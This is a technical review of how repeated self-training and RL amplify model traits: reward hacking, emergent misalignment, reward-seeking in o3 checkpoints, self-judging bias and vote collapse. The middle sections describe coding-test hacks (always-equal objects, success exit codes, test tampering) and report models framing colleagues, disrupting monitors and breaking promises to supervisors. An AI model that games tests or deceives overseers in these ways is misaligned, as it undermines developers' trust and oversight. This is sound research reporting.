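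The lucky trait still grew when the "worse" answers came from the model of two rounds earlier instead of the original. Both versions, like Wolf and colleagues' continued runs, updated the reference policy every round, so nothing pulled the model back towards the original.

### Adding a reward that favours the trait

The SFT and document experiments leave out selection, the part of post-training that most often spreads a flaw. Every sampled answer went into the next dataset, whether or not a person or a reward model would have liked it. These results are good evidence that copying alone rarely amplifies a trait, but they cannot show that a trait will remain stable in a pipeline that keeps only the highest-scoring answers. The DPO experiments did favor some answers over others, but based on how recent they were rather than how good they were.

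Amplification was also easier to produce than it would be in practice because the seed examples were extreme and the team mixed in no human-written data. However, the datasets were tiny, and a 12-question test could miss a slow drift.

A reward can favour a trait without anyone intending it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes between generations. Let $z(x,y)$ be the amount of the trait in an answer, $T_t$ its average under policy $\pi_t$, and $\omega_t = \pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)/\pi_t(y \mid x)$ the factor by which an update changes the answer's probability. Because $\omega_t$ averages one under the old policy,

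$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\omega_t z] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[z] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(\omega_t, z).$$

A trait becomes more common if the answers that training reinforces tend to contain it, even if the trait does not cause their high reward.

In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality. A trait correlated with high quality became more common during training, and one correlated with low quality became rarer, even though the reward formula included neither trait.

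Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When suggestions are right 90% of the time, a model that just copies them earns nearly the full reward. The team measured sycophancy by giving the model wrong suggestions and checking how far its answers moved towards them. The covariance closely accounted for the measured change in sycophancy.

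This agreement is partly guaranteed because the equation is an identity. Calculating $\omega_t$ requires the updated model, so the equation can explain a change after an update but not predict it. A developer can still use it to check whether an update favours a trait that nobody meant to reward. But it does not explain why training on one kind of prompt changes answers to another, which is the central question when a model learns to cheat at coding.

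### Whether reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training. In the original example, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with reinforcement learning. Its models learned to exploit coding environments that Anthropic uses to train Claude, and then misbehaved in tests unrelated to those environments.

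Outside researchers lack those environments and Claude's weights, so the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The new version used programming-contest problems that a model could pass with any of three hacks: returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the program with a success code, or tampering with the test software through a configuration file.

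As in Anthropic's study, the models learned about the hacks in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the document version, the team first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts about the hacks, then ran RL with prompts that did not mention them. For comparison, the team ran the same RL with the hacks disabled.

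All four models learned to hack in the prompted version, at most settings of the KL penalty. In the document version, the two Olmo 3 models learned to hack, but the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had already post-trained, did not. The table shows the results for the Olmo models in the document version, with two runs each. The overall score is the average of six tests, and the table includes the two most affected.

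| Model and run | Overall score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The colleague test alone accounts for 10.8 points of the 12.8% overall score, so the score mostly reflects behaviour on that test rather than a general change of character. The comparison model for Olmo 7B, which could not hack, also drifted towards misbehaviour, so it is less clear how much of the 7B result came from hacking. The increase for Olmo 32B was statistically significant.

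The documents themselves may have caused some of the misbehaviour. Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b scored significantly worse after reading them, before any RL, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect. But the documents can't explain all of it, because Olmo 32B reached an overall score of 6.4% and framed the colleague 27% of the time in the prompted version, which used no documents.

Golechha and colleagues hand-picked most of the checkpoints they tested from just after hacking had peaked. This is a reasonable way to find out whether hacking can have side effects, but it doesn't measure how often they typically occur. They also replaced the original graders with a stricter one, because the originals had counted gibberish and confusion from small models as misalignment. Differences in grading could therefore explain some of the gap between their results and Anthropic's.

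Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used RL alone to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to hack their rewards. It gave the models no documents or hints, and they discovered the hacks by trial and error across a varied set of coding tasks. Both models learned to hack often, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote that it was going to cheat. They also hacked more on some coding tasks they had not trained on. Yet they showed essentially no increase in misbehaviour on Anthropic's six tests, even after further training with a prompt that strongly condemned hacking.

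| | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude | Olmo 3, gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 |
| Source of the hacks | Documents or prompt | Documents or prompt | The models' own exploration |
| Coding tasks | Environments used to train Claude | Contest problems with three hacks | Varied tasks needing many hacks |
| Wider misbehaviour | Consistent across tests | Uneven, mostly on two tests | Almost none |

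The three studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. Redwood's models were capable of broad misalignment, since both developed it when Redwood fine-tuned them on bad examples. Descriptions of reward hacking may teach a model to treat all hacks as one kind of bad behaviour, so that learning to hack leads to other bad behaviour. A model that finds its hacks one at a time may learn only a collection of coding tricks. Testing this would require training the same model on the same tasks with and without the descriptions.

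Evidence is also mixed on inoculation prompting, a simple remedy that involves telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to hack as a form of disobedience. Anthropic found that this reduced the wider misbehaviour. In the UK reproduction, models trained with these prompts had the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor, although that comparison used only one run per prompt.

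In repeated training, it is safest for a developer not to assume that learning to cheat on tests will or won't affect a model's other behavior. Learning to cheat does not automatically make a model malicious. But if it causes a side effect in ordinary conversations, removing hacked code from the next round's SFT data will not remove that side effect.

### Reward-seeking over the course of training

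A model that hacks may learn to work out what the grader rewards and provide it, which is broader than a set of tricks but narrower than malice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A model can hack without seeking reward, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit. It can also seek reward without hacking, and as long as the grader rewards good work, it looks exactly like a model whose goal is to do the task well.

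To tell the two apart, the team changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents according to which the grader prefers one coding style, such as list comprehensions, and users prefer the alternative, for-loops. A second copy learned the reverse. If $G_f D_{\neg f}$ means that the grader prefers style $f$ while the other party prefers its opposite, the measure is

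$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f} D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model's style follows the grader. The second party is essential because, when the documents described only the grader's taste, models often inferred that users shared it. A change in style could then have been an attempt to please users.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, both against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority.

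In the clearest example, which involves honesty, the model could finish a task only by using a tool it had promised a supervisor not to use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Belief about the grader | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
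| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one. A developer who tested only under that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

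Fine-tuning on the documents that praised task completion changed the late checkpoint's behaviour little, which suggests that the checkpoint already expected graders to reward finishing the task. The team's documents also made promises and honesty more prominent in general, which probably lowered the rates in both conditions.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to Redwood's two hacking models. For list comprehensions, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack. Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less thoroughly, changed much less. The gpt-oss model had therefore become much more responsive to a grader, although it showed almost no wider misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests. These findings are compatible because the coding-style test, unlike most of Anthropic's tests, is close to what the model trained on.

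RL might make reward-seeking more common because guessing what the grader wants can increase reward in every environment, whereas a trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can dominate after training even if it is very rare at the start, provided the RL environments are diverse enough. If this holds for real models, training on more varied tasks, as is usually advised, would discourage narrow tricks but encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, goes further towards testing such arguments by introducing trait selection decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL.

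These studies cover what happens during RL, and the o3 checkpoints are stages of one run rather than separate rounds. Between checkpoints, nobody collected the model's answers into a new SFT dataset, retrained a reward model or restarted from earlier weights. If a developer continues from the last checkpoint, a tendency to seek reward will presumably carry over. It is much harder to predict whether the tendency would survive a restart from earlier weights, followed by training on selected answers from the previous model. Those answers might be good but written for the wrong reason, and a filter that checks only the answers could not detect this. The o3 experiment can't settle whether a fresh model would learn that reason along with the answers, which remains an open question.

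It is also unclear how general the upward trend is. The o3 result comes from a single run at one company. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same approach to Olmo 3 before and after RL with verifiable rewards and found no such effect. This was a small course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that RL inevitably produces reward-seeking.

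## Models that judge their own answers

In the self-training experiments, traits grew reliably only when the preferences in the training data kept favoring the same traits. A model that judges its own answers can produce such preferences, because whatever leads it to write a certain kind of answer may also lead it to score that kind of answer highly. The method is still attractive because it needs no annotators and the judge may improve along with the policy.

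### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave one model both jobs. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of five. A model had written these judgements, and the team kept only those that ranked the answers as human annotators had. They called the resulting model M1. Each later round had four steps:

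1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the team averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

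M1 produced 3,964 pairs and was trained on them to become M2. M2 then produced 6,942 pairs and was trained on them to become M3. Each round of training started from the previous model's weights.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

This put M3 ahead of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 on that test in early 2024. The later models also did better in the team's own blind ratings of answers to 50 prompts. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were smaller. Answers also more than doubled in length, which may have raised their scores from the GPT-4 judge.

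The improvement in judging is the more surprising result, since the later rounds added no new examples of judging. But Yuan and colleagues measured it on answers that people had written, whereas in training the model judged its own, so the test doesn't establish whether M3 was better than M1 at noticing its own mistakes. Agreement with people on the top scores improved less steadily. People agreed that an answer the model gave a perfect 5 was the best one available 41.5% of the time for M1, 44.3% for M2 and 43.2% for M3. The researchers called their results preliminary. They ran only three rounds on one model and did not test for reward hacking or safety.

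### Measuring self-preference

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the bias by comparing a judge with people. The judge sees pairs that contain one of its own answers and one from another model, and

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks its own} \mid \text{people prefer its own}) - P(\text{judge picks the other} \mid \text{people prefer the other}).$$

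A score of zero means the judge agrees with people equally often whether or not they prefer its answer. A score near one means it nearly always picks its own answer, and a negative score means it undervalues its own answers.

The team tested eight models on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which users voted for the better of two answers. GPT-4 had the strongest bias toward its own answers. When people preferred its answer, it agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 cases, or 42.5%. The difference between these rates, 0.520, is its bias score. Two other models had a clear bias, and the other five scored near or below zero.

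The same counts make GPT-4 look less biased towards its own answers than its score of 0.520 does. It disagreed with people on 268 pairs, choosing its own answer in 160 and the other answer in 108. It picked its own answer in 90% of all pairs, and people picked GPT-4's answer in 88%. GPT-4 was usually the better model, so many of the 278 pairs where people preferred the other answer may have been close. Even an unbiased judge would agree with people less often on close pairs.

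The judges were not told which answers were their own, so the team looked for something in the text that could explain the preference. It used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model and rises as the average probability the model gives each token falls. Most of the judges preferred answers with lower perplexity, several of them much more strongly than people did. For most judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not they had written the answer. A model's own text is predictable to it, so a general preference for predictable text would look like self-preference. The team could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so this explanation is untested for the model with the largest bias.

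If the explanation is right, using a different model as judge is not enough to avoid the bias, because a judge trained on similar data may assign the policy's answers as high a probability as it assigns its own.

### Constant and compounding bias

A judge that adds half a point to every answer it wrote itself would be unfair in a contest between two companies' models, but it would do no harm in a self-rewarding loop. The same model wrote all the answers being compared, so the bonus doesn't change their ranking. The bias does harm only if the judge favours some of the model's own answers over others, for example the more predictable ones.

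A judge's bias stays constant if the judge is a frozen copy of the original model. The faults it favours can still become more common, because every round selects for them again. If the judge is the latest policy, the bias itself can grow, because training on the chosen answers also changes the judge.

Take a model that gives the wrong year for a treaty in 60% of its answers, which makes the odds of a wrong answer 1.5 to 1. As a judge it relies on the same mistaken belief, so assume that it keeps wrong answers 1.5 times as readily as right ones. After one round of selection and training, the odds are $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, and 69% of answers are wrong. A frozen judge multiplies the odds by 1.5 again in the next round. A judge retrained with the policy now believes the wrong year more firmly, and multiplies them by 2.25. If $o_t$ is the odds of a wrong answer after round $t$,

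$$\text{frozen judge: } o_{t+1} = o_0\, o_t \qquad\qquad \text{latest policy as judge: } o_{t+1} = o_t^2.$$

| Share of wrong answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy as judge | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Latest policy as judge | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Outside judge that favours the right year by 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 31% | 23% |
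| Latest policy as judge, from a better start | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% | 0.2% |

The frozen and retrained judges give the same result in the first round, so one round isn't enough to distinguish a constant bias from a compounding one. By the third round, the retrained judge has almost the same error as the policy. Their high agreement would look like a sign of quality, even though it comes from the error they share.

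The bottom row shows why self-judging can also work well. The same loop can remove the error of a model that is right slightly more often than wrong. Self-judging reinforces the answers the model already tends to give, so the outcome depends on how often those answers are correct.

### Ten steps of self-refinement

A model's overestimate of its own work can also grow when its weights do not change. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models repeatedly criticise and revise their own answers. Each model kept a revision only if it scored the revision higher than the previous version. The tasks were translation, writing sentences that contained required concepts, and mathematics.

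The team defined self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own answer and a trusted score. Translation scores ranged from −25 (five or more severe errors) to 0 (perfect). To check the automatic scores, a graduate student rated 50 Yoruba-to-English translations by each of three models, before and after refinement.

| Self-bias in points | First translation | After ten steps |
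|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human ratings showed no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations. In one example, the source sentence described mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 reversed the meaning, writing that healthy rats developed diabetes, and at first scored its translation −11, the same score the human rater gave. After two revisions, GPT-4 had replaced a few words with synonyms but left the error in place. The human rater still scored the translation −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

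The rule for accepting revisions explains much of this growth. The model keeps a revision only if it scores it higher than the previous answer, so if the true quality stays flat, the gap between score and quality must widen. Over the ten steps, the answers moved towards the kinds of error the judge overlooks, as they do when a policy trains against a fixed reward model, but the judge did not get worse. Xu and colleagues found that larger models had less self-bias, and that accurate external feedback reduced it and led to real improvements.

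### Labels from a majority vote

For problems with a short final answer, a model can label its own training data by voting. It solves each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Voting often works because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to many different ones. It fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used voting to train models without any outside problems. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger to write mathematics problems and a Solver to answer them. In each round, RL first trains the Challenger while the Solver stays fixed. The Solver answers each new problem ten times, and if a share $\hat p$ of its answers match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

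$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when exactly half of the answers agree. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the team keeps those on which between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers agree. Finally, RL trains the Solver to give the majority answer.

Three rounds of training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points. But according to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the accuracy of the labels, measured against a stronger model's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. By then, more than a third of the labels rewarded a wrong answer and penalised the right one. In longer runs, the Solver's scores eventually fell too, and they fell sooner in smaller models.

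The Challenger was writing harder problems, so the fall in label accuracy does not prove that the Solver was getting worse. The filter also lowers label accuracy by removing every problem on which eight or more answers agree, because the majority vote is most likely to be right on those problems. *AERO* (2026), which also has a model generate its own problems, attributes a steeper fall to harder problems. Its majority-vote labels for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were only 35% accurate by the fifth round. Labels produced by having the model correct itself were more accurate throughout, but their accuracy also declined.

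In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the problems came from an existing pool, and the model's labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as the method selected harder problems. Together these results suggest that a model's labels can become more accurate on a given set of problems while becoming less accurate on the problems it writes for itself. To tell whether the labels are improving or getting worse, a developer would need to keep some problems with known answers and check the model's vote against those answers every round.

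#### How voting collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority voting to assign rewards throughout RL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution that matched the majority answer received a reward of one. On two of the three training sets, the best test accuracy was about the same as with RL on the correct answers, and roughly double the original model's.

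On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy rose just as quickly at first. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the final performance of RL with correct answers, and then collapsed. The reward and the KL divergence both jumped as accuracy fell. The model had started to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earned the highest possible reward, since identical answers always agree. A small KL penalty during training did not prevent the collapse.

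*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards. After 846 steps, the model answered 0 to two questions, one about the mass of sucrose in a solution and one about the top speed of a wheel. Its written reasoning had reached the correct answer both times (68.4 grams for the sucrose), but it received full reward for answering 0.

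*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) partly explains this by proving that, for a given prompt, rewarding agreement with the majority drives the probability of the most likely answer towards one, whether or not that answer is correct. This alone would leave the model about as accurate as its original majority vote. It doesn't explain an answer of 0 to a question about sucrose, because 0 was surely not the model's most common answer originally. The rest of the explanation is that the same weights are trained on many prompts. The model can earn the reward by learning a consistent answer to each problem separately or by giving the same answer to all of them, which may be easier to learn when the problems are hard.

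Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so labels for 1% of the training problems were enough to choose a good stopping point.
- **Freezing the labels.** Voting once with the original model and training on those labels gave similar accuracy and much more stable training.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO held off the collapse for at least three passes through the data. The final accuracy was close to that of RL with correct answers on the full set. Sorting the problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself worked too, and needed no labels.

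The result with frozen labels is the most informative for repeated training, because it suggests that updating the labels as the model changed added instability and little accuracy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) stabilised the vote in another way, by using both the original problem and a reworded version. In tests on three Qwen models, ordinary majority voting became much less accurate during training, while voting with both versions stayed accurate.

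### Checking the judge for consistency

Open-ended answers have no final number to vote on, but a developer can still check whether a model's judgements are stable. *CREAM* (Wang, He et al., 2024) does this by comparing the judgements of successive versions of the model. The Llama models it used, with about 7 billion parameters, were too weak to score answers reliably when prompted, so it used the reward implied by DPO, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$, which is high for answers that training has made more probable.

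In each round, the current and previous versions both rank the same five answers. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of answer pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The team converts the average to a consistency rate $C = (1+\tau)/2$ and trains with the loss

$$C\, L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) + (1-C)\, L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{worst} \succ \text{best}).$$

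If the two versions agree completely, this is ordinary DPO. If they agree only half the time, the two terms have equal weight and the model learns no preference between the answers.

In ordinary self-rewarding training of Llama-3, $C$ was 0.39 between the first two versions, so they ordered most pairs in opposite ways. With the new loss, $C$ was 0.73 between the first two versions and 0.92 a round later. Successive versions can agree and still be wrong, because each inherits mistakes from the one before. The judges still ranked at most about 70% of pairs correctly.

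Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compare two judges within the same version of a model. One is the model prompted to choose the better answer, and the other is the reward implied by DPO. In ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, the judges disagreed on about half of the answer pairs, the rate expected if both chose at random. The team trained the judges to agree and used a pair for DPO only when they did. The judges were more accurate on RewardBench when they agreed.

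The table compares both methods with ordinary self-rewarding and with an external reward model, after two rounds of preference training for the Llama models and three for Mistral. The Llama figures are average accuracy on five benchmarks, and the Mistral figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Llama-3 | Llama-2 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80.2% | 49.4% | 10–11% |
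| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.7% | 40.1% | 10.7% |
| With a consistency check | 83.4% | 50.5% | 24.9% |
| External reward model | 82.1% | 59.4% | 15.9% |

Ordinary self-rewarding barely improved Llama-3 and Mistral-7B and made Llama-2 much worse. Yuan and colleagues' success with a model ten times larger may not carry over to models that start out as poor judges.

Consistency checks prevented the damage, but the details of the check may matter less than trusting the labels less. When Wang and colleagues replaced the measured consistency rate with a fixed value chosen by search, Llama-2 still reached 49.9%, close to the full method's 50.5%. The measured rate helped Llama-3 more, which reached 83.4% with it and 81.3% with a fixed value. Zhou and colleagues found that their method kept most of its advantage when they left out either the training for agreement or the selection of agreed pairs.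 Their full method included other improvements, such as four versions of the judging prompt and a correction for length, so consistency alone does not explain its advantage over ordinary self-rewarding.

#### Separate judges

An external judge helped most with the weakest policy, Llama-2, raising its score by ten points, while the consistency check raised it by only one. The comparison somewhat favors the external judge, because Wang and colleagues also gave it the correct labels for the benchmark tasks. For Mistral-7B, an external reward model did worse than the consistency check. Zhou and colleagues suggest this was because the reward model had never trained on the policy's own answers, a weakness that also makes reward models less reliable as the policy changes.

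A separate judge therefore needs to be accurate on the current policy's answers as well as independent of the policy. Wataoka and colleagues proposed using several judges and giving each less weight on answers that are unusually predictable to it, but did not test this. Another option is to keep the self-judging loop but add outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) does this for R-Zero by showing the Challenger a few human-written problems as examples and mixing human-written problems into the Solver's training.

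### The case for self-judging

The main argument for self-judging is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A model that finds a proof in one attempt out of ten may still pick it out from the other nine, and training on the answers it picks then makes good proofs more common. Each round can improve the model as long as the answers it picks are better than its average answer.

A model that judges its own answers can keep improving for several rounds. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model trained without labels on a geospatial reasoning task improved in each of six rounds, from 63.2% to 71.3% on the test set. The gains then levelled off, but accuracy kept rising in a second experiment that added new data every round. The plateau therefore came mainly from a lack of varied data, and there was no sign that the judge was failing.

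The wider literature is less favourable to loops with no outside check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that models learn from, from formal verifiers as the strongest to a model's unaided assessment of itself as the weakest. It found that researchers tended to demonstrate stronger improvement with stronger signals.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a theoretical guarantee. In their model, the reward for an answer is its own log-probability, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, and each round uses the last policy as the reference for a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy under that penalty is

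$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the odds between any two answers, exactly as in the treaty example.

The guarantee concerns the policy's most likely answer to a prompt, $y_T^*(x)$, after $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the policy gives this answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most

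$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}} + q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{cn}}.$$

$\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the original model was. It is the average of one divided by the probability of the top answer, so it equals 1,000 if that probability is always 0.1%. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with each round, so even a very unsure model eventually becomes confident. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can fail to achieve this when $\kappa_0$ is large compared with $n$, whatever the algorithm.

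The proof needs three assumptions. The model must be able to represent the best policy exactly. The model's top answer must have a probability of at least $c$ for every prompt in every round, and must beat the runner-up by a fixed margin, $\gamma$, in log-probability. The condition on $c$ is hard to meet for long answers. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003%. Even with $\gamma\delta = 1$, the first term of the bound would then give no useful limit until $n$ passed about 38,000 samples per round.

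A more basic limit is that the theorem doesn't require the model's answers to be correct. It guarantees only that the model will become confident in the answer it rates highest, so a model that answered 0 to every question with complete certainty would satisfy it.

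## Loss of variety as each round filters the data

As a policy puts more probability on one answer, it produces the alternatives less often. This can happen even with an accurate scorer, because selecting good answers removes variety along with mistakes. The loss also slows improvement in later rounds, since developers can only select from answers the policy still produces.

### Keeping the top half

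Suppose that the quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each round, developers keep the better half of the answers. The next policy's answers are again normally distributed, with the mean and standard deviation of the kept half:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \sigma_t\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \approx \mu_t + 0.80\,\sigma_t, \qquad \sigma_{t+1} = \sigma_t\sqrt{1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.60\,\sigma_t.$$

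| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Gain in mean quality | – | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Mean quality | 0 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| Answers with quality above 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 30 billion |

Each gain is 0.60 times the one before, so the total gain stays below about $0.80/(1-0.60) = 2.0$ however many rounds the developers run. In 1,000 answers drawn from the original policy, there is a 74% chance that at least one has quality above 3. After three rounds the average answer is much better, but the policy practically never produces one above 3.

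The shrinking spread causes the cap. If something restored the standard deviation to 1 before every round, five rounds would gain 4.0 in total instead of 1.85.

The example assumes that quality is a single number, that the scorer measures it exactly, and that the new policy learns only the mean and spread of the kept answers. A real model may generalise, for instance by combining two good solutions into a better one. A real scorer makes mistakes, which would reduce both the narrowing and the gain in each round.

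*Break Step* (2026) describes a real loop that also keeps half the outputs. A model continues 4,200 prompts, a quality filter keeps 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on them. Variety of wording fell quickly in StableLM-2-1.6B and slowly in SmolLM2-1.7B, so the factor of 0.60 is not universal. The runs reused a random seed, which may have affected these speeds.

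### Measuring variety

A policy can have variety in its wording, its methods and the problems it solves, and it can lose one kind while keeping another.

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero if the policy gives all the probability to one next token, and 0.69 nats if it splits the probability equally between two. Researchers usually average it over all the tokens in a set of answers. Entropy doesn't show whether the likely tokens are synonyms or the starts of different proofs.

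The distinct n-gram score measures variety in wording more directly. It is the number of different $n$-word sequences divided by the total number of $n$-word sequences. If a policy writes the same answer twice, and that answer has ten words, all different, the distinct 1-gram score is 10/20, or 0.5. Longer texts repeat more phrases, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length.

Researchers compare the meaning of answers by converting them into numerical vectors called embeddings and measuring the distances between the vectors. To compare solution methods, they can count the different equations or have a language model group the solutions by strategy.

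The range of problems solved is what pass@k measures. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a problem are correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. Take a policy that solves every problem on 30% of attempts, and another that solves half the problems on 80% of attempts and the rest never. The second has the better pass@1, 40% against 30%, but its pass@8 is only 50%, against 94%.

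However, pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that it depends only on each problem's probability of a correct answer. A policy that always writes the same proof can have the same pass@k as one that writes five different proofs.

### Self-improvement reversal

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024), an early study of repeated rounds, found that accuracy rose while the variety of answers fell. The team trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on commonsense questions, school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short Python programs. They first trained each model with SFT on the datasets' own answers. In each round after that, the model generated 50 answers per problem, and the team checked them against the known answers. They then continued training with SFT on the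 correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or the two in alternation.

Pass@1 rose with all three methods. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B improved from 41.6% to 53.9% with repeated SFT, and Mistral-7B from 61.8% to 72.8% with the alternating method. Scores typically levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

Meanwhile, Mistral-7B's answers became more alike in wording, meaning and equations under every method. Both its correct and incorrect answers lost variety, so training had done more than remove mistakes. The team called the pattern self-improvement reversal.

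Wu and colleagues also gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had missed and later versions had solved, and it solved nearly all of them. They concluded that later rounds had mostly taught the model to choose better among answers it could already write. The commonsense questions are weak evidence for this because each had five options, so 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one.

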